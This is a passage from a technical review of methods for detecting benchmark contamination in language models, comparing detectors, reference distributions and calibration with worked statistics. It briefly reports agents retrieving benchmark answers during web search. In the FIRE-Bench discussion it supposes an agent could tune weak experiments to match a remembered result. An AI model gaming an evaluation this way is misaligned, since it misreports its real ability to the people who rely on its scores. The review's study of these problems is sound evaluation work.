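| Nearly the same path | 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.96 | 5/6 | 0.80 |
| A different path | 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.48 | 6/8 | 0.36 |
| The same path after one extra opening token | 0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.6, 0 | 0 | 6/7 | 0 |

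As the last row shows, a short preamble can hide a repeated solution because the formula compares entropies position by position. Real answers are longer and less sparse, which should reduce this effect.

The reference in Self-Critique is the model's own behaviour when told to take a different approach. Self-Critique flags an item if the model's output is too close to this reference, whereas most methods flag outputs that are far from the reference. The cosine does not depend on overall scale, so halving every entropy in an answer leaves the score unchanged. This is an advantage over measuring entropy directly, because a model that has merely become more certain everywhere does not automatically look contaminated.

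False alarms remain possible. If a problem has only one practical method, even an uncontaminated model has no other method to use, and a model that ignores the instruction will score high on every problem.

When Tao and colleagues asked for an unconventional solution without showing the model its first answer, detection fell to about chance. The wording of the request mattered much less, since the original and five paraphrases gave AUCs between 0.70 and 0.76 on one set of problems.

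### The RL-MIA tests

Tao and colleagues tested the method on RL-MIA, a benchmark they built to simulate leaks during reinforcement learning. They added half of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and half of the AIME 2025 problems to about 46,000 other mathematics problems. The model trained on each leaked problem twice.

They also used two kinds of computer-generated puzzle, which reduces the risk that the items were in the model's pretraining data. In Knights and Knaves, the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. In SAT puzzles, the solver must find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. For each kind, they leaked 50 puzzles, with three exposures each, and kept 50 clean.

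The table gives AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Recall measures how the probability of a text changes when unrelated, unseen text precedes it. Entropy-Noise uses the same kind of prefix but compares entropies. Entropy-Temp compares the entropies of randomly sampled answers.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
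| Perplexity | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.53 |
| Min-k% Prob | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.49 / 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
| CDD | 0.57 / 0.49 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
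| Entropy-Temp | 0.64 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.54 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| Entropy-Noise | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.62 / 0.55 |
| Self-Critique | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.64 |

Self-Critique had the best average on both models, and it was the only method with an AUC above 0.60 in all eight tests. The individual results are much less certain. With 15 leaked and 15 clean problems, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09. On the SAT puzzles with DeepSeek's model, the 95% interval was 0.55 to 0.77 for Self-Critique and 0.52 to 0.75 for perplexity. Self-Critique's consistency across tests is stronger evidence for the method than any single result. That consistency extended to two more models, with averages of 0.74 on AIME for Qwen2.5-7B-Math and 0.62 on the puzzles for Llama 3.1 8B.

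Exposure to a benchmark during pretraining can make contamination from reinforcement learning harder to detect. Tao and colleagues included half of the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark known to have leaked into pretraining data, in the reinforcement learning data of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Self-Critique detected the leaked problems with an AUC of only 0.59. The AUC rose to 0.88 on the tenth of the problems that a perplexity test ranked as least affected by pretraining, but was 0.54 on a random tenth. Popular older benchmarks, which are the most suspected of contamination, may therefore be the hardest to check this way.

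Classifying an item as leaked or clean also requires a threshold for the score. The F1 scores in the study use whichever threshold best separated the leaked and clean items. On Knights and Knaves, this gave 0.69 for the Qwen model, compared with 0.67 for flagging every puzzle as leaked. An auditor who does not know which items leaked would need comparable items known to be clean to set a threshold.

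Another obstacle is that the method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not return, although Tao and colleagues describe it as black-box. Using only the three most likely tokens at each step works almost as well as using the top 50, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.72 on AIME 2025. Some services also do not allow greedy decoding, which worked best in the study. The experiments covered only small models, and mainly mathematics and logic. Tao and colleagues note that programming tasks might produce a different pattern because they have more valid solutions.

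### Retests and newer detectors

Self-Critique performed poorly when Zhang and colleagues tested it on eight models, with an average AUC of 0.51. Four of the eight were produced by training the two base models from Tao's team's study on the same two kinds of puzzle. On these four, the AUC was between 0.43 and 0.54, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 in the earlier study. The training runs were separate, so the signal may depend on details of the training, which would make the detector hard to rely on.

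Zhang and colleagues propose Min-kNN Distance, which again compares sampled answers. The tester calculates the edit distance between every pair of answers, divides it by the length of the longer answer, and finds each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour. The score is the average of the k smallest of these distances, and a low score suggests leakage.

Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually left several solution patterns per problem. Suppose three of six answers follow one method almost word for word, two follow another, and the last is unlike the rest. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60, so with k = 4 the score is about 0.06. But CDD would find almost no near-copies if the greedy answer resembled the last one.

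The next table averages their results separately for four models trained with deliberate leaks and four public reasoning models.

| Method | Deliberate leaks | Public models |
|---|---|---|
| Min-kNN Distance | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Self-Critique | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| CDD | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The figures for deliberate leaks are better evidence than those for the public models, although they are slightly lower. For the public models, the leaked items came from each model's training data and the clean ones from other sources, including AIME and Omni-MATH. The two groups probably differ in difficulty and style, which would explain why perplexity does so much better on these models. Harder problems could also produce more varied answers whether or not they leaked. On the models with deliberate leaks, Min-kNN Distance ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, a real but modest signal. Its practical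 advantage is that it needs only sampled text, although that text should include the model's reasoning.

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations instead of its outputs. It removes key information from a question and its paraphrases, measures how the representations change, and compares those changes with the ones for clean questions. Its AUC on three public models was 0.63, 0.80 and 0.54, compared with 0.70, 0.44 and 0.42 for Self-Critique. All the clean problems came from AIME 2026 and the leaked ones from the models' training sets, so differences in date and source could explain much of either method's result.

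The best-controlled strong results come from a method that needs far more access. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, use the model from just before reinforcement learning as the reference. Their method, DIBA, samples eight answers per question from each version and measures two kinds of change. One is the change in accuracy. The other is the shift in token probabilities, which they estimate partly by averaging

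ρ − 1 − ln ρ

over the tokens of the newer model's answers, where ρ is the older model's probability for a token divided by the newer model's. If a token's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9, ρ is 0.56 and the token contributes 0.14. If nothing changed, it contributes zero. A classifier trained on questions with known membership then combines these measurements.

Liu and colleagues drew both leaked and clean problems from the MATH test set, so the two groups do not differ in source or date. On Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, DIBA's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84, while none of 13 adapted older methods exceeded 0.65. DIBA identified 7% to 15% of the leaked problems at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But a full training run passed through the data 60 times, far more than in RL-MIA.

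Detection depended heavily on whether the model had anything to learn from a problem. These are the AUCs for the 7-billion-parameter model under GRPO and a variant called DAPO:

| Problems | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved, before and after training | 0.525 | 0.485 |
| Never solved, before or after | 0.661 | 0.528 |
| All others | 0.877 | 0.937 |

The advantage formula explains the first row. If every answer is already correct, training hardly changes the model's behaviour on that problem, so the leak is nearly undetectable but also adds little to the score. False alarms mostly came from easy problems outside the training set that the model had learned to solve better by practising on other problems. A classifier trained on one algorithm also performed poorly on the other, so an auditor needs both versions of the model and some knowledge of how the developer trained it.

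## Defining the reference for composite tasks

DIBA detected leaks much better on some problems than on others, so its AUC for a whole benchmark depends on the benchmark's mix of problems. The mix also affects every other method that compares a model with an expected distribution. A composite task is a task or benchmark whose result depends on several subjects, skills, steps or answer formats. Its expected result combines several distributions, so a tester who knows each distribution exactly can still get the expected result wrong by combining them in the wrong proportions.

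### Subjects, skills, steps and formats

MMLU mixes subjects, with separate questions for each. If Qₖ is the expected distribution of scores for subject k and wₖ is that subject's share of the questions, the expected distribution for a randomly chosen question is

Q = Σ wₖQₖ.

A leak in one subject changes only one term of this sum, so a small weight can hide a large change.

Many tasks also mix skills, sometimes within one question. A word problem, for example, requires both reading and arithmetic. Suppose a clean model reads 40% of such problems correctly and does 90% of the arithmetic correctly, and that the two are independent. It solves 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the problems. A model that scores 65% on each skill has the same average but solves 42%. The expected score therefore depends on how the model's ability is divided between the skills as well as on its average ability.

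When a task consists of a chain of steps, the expected distribution is a product:

Q(y|x) = Π Q(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Here yᵢ is what the model does at step i. The behavior to expect at the fifth step depends on what the model did in the first four, so that step has no single reference distribution.

Answer format affects scores. It also affects how much a model's answers vary, as CDD's false alarms on multiple-choice questions showed. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, includes both multiple-choice and open-ended items, so a single expected peakedness would be too low for the multiple-choice items and too high for the open-ended ones.

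### A leak in one part of a benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has four parts with 50 questions each, and a clean model scores 50% on every part. One part leaks, and the model's score on it rises to 90%. The tester compares the benchmark with an equally large set of matched new questions, on which the model still scores 50%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, p̄ is their average and n is the number of questions in each set, the difference in standard errors is

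z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n).

| Comparison | Questions in each set | Benchmark | New questions | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 200 | 60% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Leaked part only | 50 | 90% | 50% | 4.4 |

Chance alone produces a difference of at least two standard errors, in either direction, about once in 20 comparisons, and one of at least 4.4 less than once in 50,000. The leaked part gives much stronger evidence than the full set with a quarter of the questions, because the other 150 add noise but no sign of the leak.

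If a leak affects only a share w of the questions, z for the whole benchmark is roughly √w times z for the leaked part. The whole-benchmark z is therefore about half the leaked part's z if a quarter of the questions leaked, and about an eighth of it if one of 57 equally large subjects leaked.

Splitting the benchmark helps only if the leaked questions are concentrated in some of the parts. If they were spread evenly and raised the score on every part from 50% to 60%, z would still be 2.0 for the whole benchmark but only 1.0 for each part. A tester who looked only at the parts would probably miss the leak.

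### A clean model with uneven skills

A difference in task mix between the benchmark and its reference can also look like a leak. Suppose a clean model scores 90% on arithmetic and 40% on reading. The original benchmark is 70% arithmetic and 30% reading, so the model scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75%. The reference benchmark has equal numbers of arithmetic and reading questions, so the model scores 65%.

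Now suppose the other models used for comparison are equally good at both skills. Their scores do not depend on the mix of skills, so one that scores 65% on the reference benchmark also scores 65% on the original. The tester therefore expects 65% from the tested model, observes 75%, and finds an excess of 10 points even though nothing leaked.

The size of this error is

(w − v)(g_M − g_R),

where w and v are the shares of arithmetic in the original and reference benchmarks, g_M is the suspect model's arithmetic score minus its reading score, and g_R is the same difference for the reference models. In the example it is 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. The error disappears if the two benchmarks have the same mix or if the reference models have the same imbalance as the suspect.

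Adding questions makes the false alarm more convincing. With 100 questions in each benchmark, the 10-point excess has a standard error of about 6.4 points, so z is 1.6. With 1,000 questions in each, z is 4.9.

The same mechanism can hide a real leak. A clean model that scores 40% on arithmetic and 90% on reading would score 55% on the original benchmark and 65% on the reference. A leak that added 10 points to its original score would raise it to the 65% expected from the reference.

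### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a clean model repeats its usual choice with probability 0.9 at each step of a ten-step task, regardless of what it did before. A complete run then matches its usual run with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If one step leaks and the model now always repeats its usual choice there, the probability rises to 0.9⁹, or 39%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at a 5% significance level, a tester would need about 2,400 runs each from the suspect model and a clean one. Comparing only the leaked step, where the match rates are 100% and 90%, would take roughly 70 runs from each. Complete runs would match 73% of the time only if seven of the ten steps had leaked.

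Token probabilities reduce this problem but don't remove it. The log-likelihood ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the ratios for its steps. Suppose an answer has ten steps, a leak adds 0.5 to the ratio at one of them, and the ratio at each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The leak shifts the ratio at that step by 2.5 standard deviations. The sum over all ten steps has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √10 = 0.63, so the same leak shifts it by only 0.8 standard deviations.

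Steps in real tasks are seldom independent. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DVBench*, tested agents on 95 tasks in chip verification, which means checking that a chip design behaves as specified before anyone manufactures it. The agent lists the features to check, plans the tests, writes a program that predicts the chip's correct outputs, and builds a testbench that runs the checks. The task counts as a success only if the result meets five requirements. These are the figures for the best configuration, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex:

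| Requirement | Tasks that met it |
|---|---|
| The testbench compiles | 100% |
| It accepts the correct design | 94.7% |
| The program predicts every output correctly | 70.5% |
| The testbench detects all ten planted bugs | 55.8% |
| The tests cover at least 90% of the design on four measures | 36.8% |
| All five | 21.1% |

If the requirements were independent, the agent would meet all five on 13.7% of the tasks, or about 13. It met all five on 20, because success on one requirement tends to go with success on the others. A tester who multiplied the five rates to get the expected score would find an excess of seven tasks, or about two standard errors, even with no leak.

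The table also shows that the effect of a leak depends on where it occurs. A leak that helps with compilation could not raise the overall score, since every testbench already compiles. A leak that helps at the start could affect every later step. Across the 13 configurations that Qian and colleagues tested, the quality of the test plan correlated with overall success (0.89). This may be partly because stronger models do everything better, but Qian and colleagues also traced many failures to incomplete feature lists and test plans.

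### Phi-2 and the format of its answers

The largest deviation in the ConStat study came from comparing two mathematics benchmarks with different formats. Phi-2 solved 58.9% of GSM8K, but the score expected from its result on MathQA, the reference benchmark, was only about 19%. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated the excess at 39.5 percentage points, with a 95% lower bound of 31.1.

They did not conclude that Phi-2 had memorised GSM8K. A model can write out its working on GSM8K before answering, but in their MathQA tests it had to choose an option with a single token. They suspect that Phi-2 did relatively well on GSM8K because it is a small model whose training focused on reasoning, and such models gain a lot from working through a problem in writing.

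Suppose a clean model solves 60% of problems with written working and 25% without it, while the reference models solve 30% with working and 25% without. The first model matches the reference models on the single-token benchmark, but scores 30 points higher on the benchmark that allows written working.

The comparison with new questions supports this explanation. When GPT-4 Turbo's new GSM8K-style problems were the reference, the format was the same and Phi-2 had no significant excess. Even on the human-written GSM1k problems, which gave no advantage to models trained on GPT-written text, no model's score fell by more than about 8 points. Memorised items therefore probably account for at most a small part of the 39.5 points. Practice on very similar problems could account for more, since it would also help on new questions of the same kind. Rerunning MathQA with written working would measure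 the effect of format directly.

Like Phi-2, Phi-3-mini had an excess on GSM8K relative to MathQA, in its case 19.3 points. The excess for OLMo-Instruct-7B was 10.2 points, although it solved only 11.8% of GSM8K. OLMo's training data are public, so searching them could help settle whether leakage contributed.

The larger Qwen 1.5 chat models had excesses of 6 to 13 points on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when other benchmarks served as the reference, but no significant excess relative to newly generated questions. We would expect this if the benchmarks test somewhat different abilities. It could also happen if training on leaked items improved the models' performance on all questions of the same type.

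### Comparing agents on older and newer tasks

Agent tasks present all four difficulties, because a single task can take hundreds of steps, require many skills and end in anything from a number to a program. A matched set of new tasks is also expensive to build. Some developers of agent benchmarks therefore use tasks published after a model's training cutoff as the reference, and try to correct for differences in difficulty.

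*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 tasks based on published studies of language models. An agent receives a research question, designs and runs its own experiments, and writes a conclusion. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's claims that agree with the original paper and the share of the paper's findings that the agent recovered. An agent whose model was trained on the paper might reproduce the findings from memory.

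The researchers rated each task from 1 to 3 on how many parts the investigation has, how much care it takes to rule out other explanations, and how complex the analysis is. The total determined whether the task was easy, medium or hard. Within each level, they compared tasks from before and after each model's cutoff (June 2024 for o4-mini and September 2024 for GPT-5). The numbers of tasks are in brackets, and the last column repeats the comparison with ten more tasks from other areas of machine learning.

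| Model | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Difference | Difference with 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | +16.8 | +22.5 |
| | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | −9.4 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) | +21.4 | +6.9 |
| | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) | −8.4 | −4.3 |

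Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the older tasks. They take this as a sign that there was no strong contamination, but not as proof that there was none.

Before we divided the tasks by difficulty, GPT-5 appeared to have a 15-point advantage on older tasks, averaging about 44 on them and 30 on newer ones. But six of the seven easy tasks were older than its cutoff. If we instead calculate the difference within each difficulty level and average these differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks on both sides of the cutoff, the advantage falls to about 7 points, with a standard error of about 6.5. For o4-mini, it is about 1 point, with a standard error of about 6.

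The standard error is 6.5 points, so a leak would have to add about 18 points to scores on the older tasks for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. GPT-5 averaged only 38 in this setup, so the comparison could easily miss a leak that produced a third of that score. Scores also varied a lot between runs. Claude Code, the best agent in the study, averaged 66.7 on one task with a standard deviation of 47.1 over three runs.

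Wang and colleagues also argue that the task design limits how much memory helps, because an agent that knows the paper must still write code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. But F1 measures only the conclusion. An agent that remembered the finding could run a weak experiment and still report the right result, or keep changing the experiment until it agreed with what the agent remembered.

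### Looking for recalled details

Other testers check whether a model can reproduce details that the prompt does not contain. They do not have to predict a clean model's score on the whole task, which is much harder than predicting that it would almost never produce those details.

Qian and colleagues used such a test on 60 of the DVBench tasks. They masked two passages in each specification, asked four models to fill them in, and counted only exact matches among each model's 120 answers.

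| Model | Passages recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 5.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 0% |

They conclude that the risk of substantial contamination is low. The results make widespread verbatim memorization of the specifications unlikely, but they don't show whether the 13 matches came from memorization or from predictable wording. Masking similar passages in specifications written after the models' training would show how many matches to expect from predictable wording alone. The test would also miss a model that had memorized the content but not its exact wording.

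A more serious gap is that filling in masked specification text does not test whether a model learned the chip designs' code in training. Experts wrote the specifications for the benchmark, but many of the designs came from public GitHub repositories. Although DVBench hides the design's code from the agent, a model that learned the code in training could use it to predict the chip's outputs.

The details that OpenAI recovered from SWE-bench Verified are harder to explain without leakage. GPT-5 asked the questions. It had each task's identifier, description, official fix and tests, and could change its approach after every reply. An automated judge rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

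The published examples vary in strength. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the software should not query a database when the username is missing, and it proposed returning early. A good programmer might do the same, but the model also checked for a missing password, as the official fix does. In another task, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and reproduced the corrected validation pattern and the line numbers of the change. A clean model would almost certainly not guess those line numbers, so this match is stronger evidence than a difference of several points in an overall score.

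The examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much higher they scored as a result. OpenAI does not report what share of the tasks gave strong results, or how often the same questioning would produce an apparent match from a model that could not have seen the tasks.

Flawed tests provide another reference point. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. One task, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A clean model should rarely pass such a test, so passing suggests contamination, but it is not conclusive because a model may guess a natural name or infer it from the conventions of the surrounding code.

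OpenAI ran the same questioning on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of programming tasks, and found fewer and milder signs of contamination. No model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

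The best score on the 731 public tasks had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A clean model could score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The benchmark mixes tasks that are too hard to pass with tasks that are too easy. Without knowing how many of each a clean model would pass, a tester cannot say whether 80.3% is higher than expected.

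### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can find a benchmark's answers while taking the test, even if they were not in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this separate route of leakage in agents that search the web over many turns before answering. They distinguish search results that point to benchmark pages, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer.

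Three checks were used to detect these cases. The first matched web addresses against known benchmark sites, the second measured how much of the question appeared in the retrieved text, and the third used a language model to check for the answer. On one benchmark, the third check found 83% of the cases that human annotators had identified, without false alarms.

The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved both the question and its answer in 507 of 2,089 cases (24%). It then answered about 95% of those questions correctly.

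Estimating how much this raised the score again requires finding the right reference. Wang and colleagues compare groups of questions on the assumption that they are equally difficult, but their own results cast doubt on it. The agent was right only 62% of the time when it found the text of a MedMCQA question but not the answer, compared with 90% when its searches returned no benchmark pages. Seeing the question on a website is unlikely to have made the agent so much worse. It may search longer when a question is hard, and so come across more benchmark pages.

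The study reports that leakage raised scores by up to 4 points, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's score of 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which it found no benchmark pages. But the detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. Differences in difficulty, leaks the detector missed, or chance could explain the rest.

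Even frequent leakage can have little effect on a score that is already high. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search added only 2 points, including any legitimate help it gave. The 97% could still reflect answers learned in training, which remain available when search is off.

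Rerunning the same questions with the leaked pages blocked avoids comparing different groups of questions. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that an improved check found 11 answers that a multi-agent system had reached in an unintended way on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. After Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points, nearly four times as much.

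*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to shortcuts in general, including public solutions, by comparing an agent's score on a task with its score when the shortcut is unavailable. Evaluators can't block a model's memory in the same way. An agent may run a search only to confirm an answer it already knows, a possibility raised in the subtitle of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026). Evaluators can use a search log to find where an answer appeared during the test, but not to rule out that the model already knew it.

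### What better references cost

Testing each part of a benchmark separately reveals concentrated leaks, but every part then needs enough questions of its own. The next table shows how many questions the suspect part and its reference each need for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in score at the 5% significance level, assuming a clean model would score 50%.

| Rise in score | Questions needed in each set |
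|---|---|
| 40 points | 17 |
| 20 points | 90 |
| 10 points | 385 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |

A benchmark with 2,000 questions in 20 subjects has only 100 per subject, so the tester could reliably detect a rise of about 20 points in a subject's score but not one of 10. Correcting for the 20 separate tests makes the smallest detectable rise even larger. The tester must also choose which parts of the benchmark to test before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily find a group of questions on which the model did unusually well by chance.

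Matching the reference's mix of tasks to the benchmark's prevents false alarms like the one in the arithmetic and reading example. The tester can build a reference with the right proportions or reweight an existing one. Weighting the model's 90% on arithmetic by 0.7 and its 40% on reading by 0.3 gives the correct expected score of 75%.

Reweighting makes the reference somewhat less precise, because some questions then count more than others. If scores vary equally in both subjects, a reference with 50 questions on each is as precise after reweighting to 70/30 as a set of 86 questions already split 70/30. After reweighting to 90/10, it is only as precise as a set of 61 questions already split 90/10.

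Reweighting also assumes that "arithmetic" means the same thing in both benchmarks. If one has single-step sums and the other has long word problems, equal proportions will not make them comparable. Reweighting cannot add what the reference lacks. Because the MathQA test required single-token answers, no selection of its questions would have shown how well Phi-2 does with written working. A random split of one pool of questions would match subjects, skills and formats together, but outsiders cannot make such a split.

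Comparing tasks of equal difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that leakage has not affected. If the tester rates tasks by how many models solve them, leaked tasks will look easy and their high scores will seem normal. FIRE-Bench's ratings avoid this because they do not use the agents' results, but they have only three broad levels, so tasks at the same level can still differ in difficulty. More levels would match the tasks more closely but leave fewer tasks in each comparison. With 30 tasks, one of the six comparisons already had a single task on one side.

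For chained tasks, the tester can compare each step using only the runs in which the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose step 2 succeeds 80% of the time after a correct step 1 and 20% of the time after an incorrect one. A clean model that gets step 1 right half the time will complete step 2 in 50% of its runs. If only step 1 has leaked, a contaminated model that always gets it right will complete step 2 in 80% of its runs, although step 2 has not leaked. Among runs with a correct step 1, both models complete step 2 80% of the time, but this comparison discards half of the clean model's runs.

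This selection can create a new bias. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a clean model gets step 1 right only on the easy ones. Step 2 succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. Among runs with a correct step 1, the clean model's success rate at step 2 is therefore 90%. A model that has memorised step 1 gets past it on every task, so its rate at step 2 is 70%. A leak at step 2 could raise that rate by 20 points without pushing it above the clean model's 90%.

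Giving every model the same correct result for step 1 would solve this problem, because they would all then attempt step 2 on the same tasks. In DVBench, for instance, a tester could supply the experts' feature list and test plan and compare only the testbenches. This method requires a correct intermediate result for every task, and it could not detect a leak in the steps that the tester supplied.

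## From a deviation to a finding of leakage

Suppose the suspect model still deviates from a reference that has the right mix of subjects and formats. To conclude that the benchmark leaked, the tester also needs to know that nothing other than leakage explains the deviation (the exclusion premise) and that the threshold has a known error rate (the calibration premise). Testers usually check both premises with items that they know the model has not seen. Those items tend to differ from the benchmark in other ways too, and these differences can themselves cause a deviation.

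### Other explanations for a deviation

The most obvious alternative explanation for a deviation is difficulty. Any capable model answers an easy question confidently and consistently, whether or not it has seen it before. Models also predict program code much better than ordinary web pages, and formulaic writing better than writing in an unusual style. The date of writing affects predictions too, because a model knows little about names and events from after its training. A model may also have become good at a kind of task by practising on similar problems, or its skills may be uneven in a way that happens to suit the benchmark.

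Fu and colleagues measured the effect of subject matter with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and nine parts of the Pile. After perplexity had failed to distinguish seen from unseen texts within single parts, they took the seen texts from one part and the unseen texts from another. The AUC was high when the seen texts came from the more predictable part and low when they came from the less predictable one. In the low cases, the detector mostly ranked unseen texts as likelier members than seen ones.

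The average perplexities explain this result. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, they were 3.2 on both seen and unseen code from GitHub, 15.0 on seen web pages and 15.7 on unseen ones. Code and web pages differ by about 12, while seen and unseen web pages differ by 0.7, which could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues found a similar trend with low-probability tokens, token memorisation and entropy. They conclude that many detectors measure how well a model fits a text, which it can do without having memorised it.

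### Separating the groups without the model

A simple way to look for such differences is to try to separate members from non-members without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this for eight published test sets. Their classifiers used only the text and still outperformed the best published detector on every set.

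| Test set | Measure | Best published detector | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, two neighbouring months | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
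| LAION-MI (image captions) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The methods were crude. WikiMIA consists of Wikipedia articles about events, with members from before 2017 and non-members from after the start of 2023. A rule that called an article a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later found 52.3% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%. A classifier based only on word counts reached 94.7%. For one of the arXiv sets, Das and colleagues used only the years in each paper's citations.

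Some of the margins in the table are tiny, and the comparisons on non-public test sets are approximate because the researchers had to rebuild those sets. The published detectors may have found traces of training, but the results on these test sets cannot settle this, because a detector could score just as well by picking up differences in the texts. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *SoK* about six datasets that more than ten papers had used to evaluate detectors.

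Narrowing the gap in dates helps but does not solve the problem. Meeus and colleagues suggest borrowing from regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just before and just after a cutoff. But even neighbouring months can differ. Das and colleagues found that arXiv papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4" as papers from February.

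Matching the groups on average may not be enough either. LAION-MI uses English translations of the non-members' captions and includes only captions that a classifier had trouble sorting into members and non-members. Some members still stood out, for example because their captions contained Russian letters. An auditor can also use a classifier to check whether sets are matched, as Braun requires, but a subtler difference may remain even if a simple classifier fails to separate them.

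This check cannot detect the effect of general skill, because a model that has practised a type of problem may do unusually well on texts that look no different from the rest. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that detectors often flag unseen items that closely resemble a training item. In Rezaei and Liu's example, an auditor uses a detector in court to show that a developer trained on certain data, and the developer could respond by showing how often the same detector flags similar items that were never in the training set. They argue that detectors can identify a memorised group of similar items, but not which of them the developer used. Duan and colleagues suggest that detectors do poorly on pretraining data for a related reason, which is that seen and unseen texts overlap too much to be clearly distinguished.

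### Where thresholds come from

Dong and colleagues set CDD's threshold by intuition, while Sela fitted it to test items whose membership was known. A more principled method is to score a set of known clean items and choose the threshold that only 5% of them exceed. The false-positive rate is then 5% for new clean items of the same kind, but the same rate holds for the benchmark's unleaked items only if their scores have the same distribution as the clean set's.

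The next table shows what happens if they do not. It assumes that clean scores follow a normal distribution and that a higher score is more suspicious.

| Average score of the benchmark's unleaked items | False positives with a 5% threshold | False positives with a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the clean set | 5% | 1% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 13% | 3.4% |
| One standard deviation higher | 26% | 9.2% |

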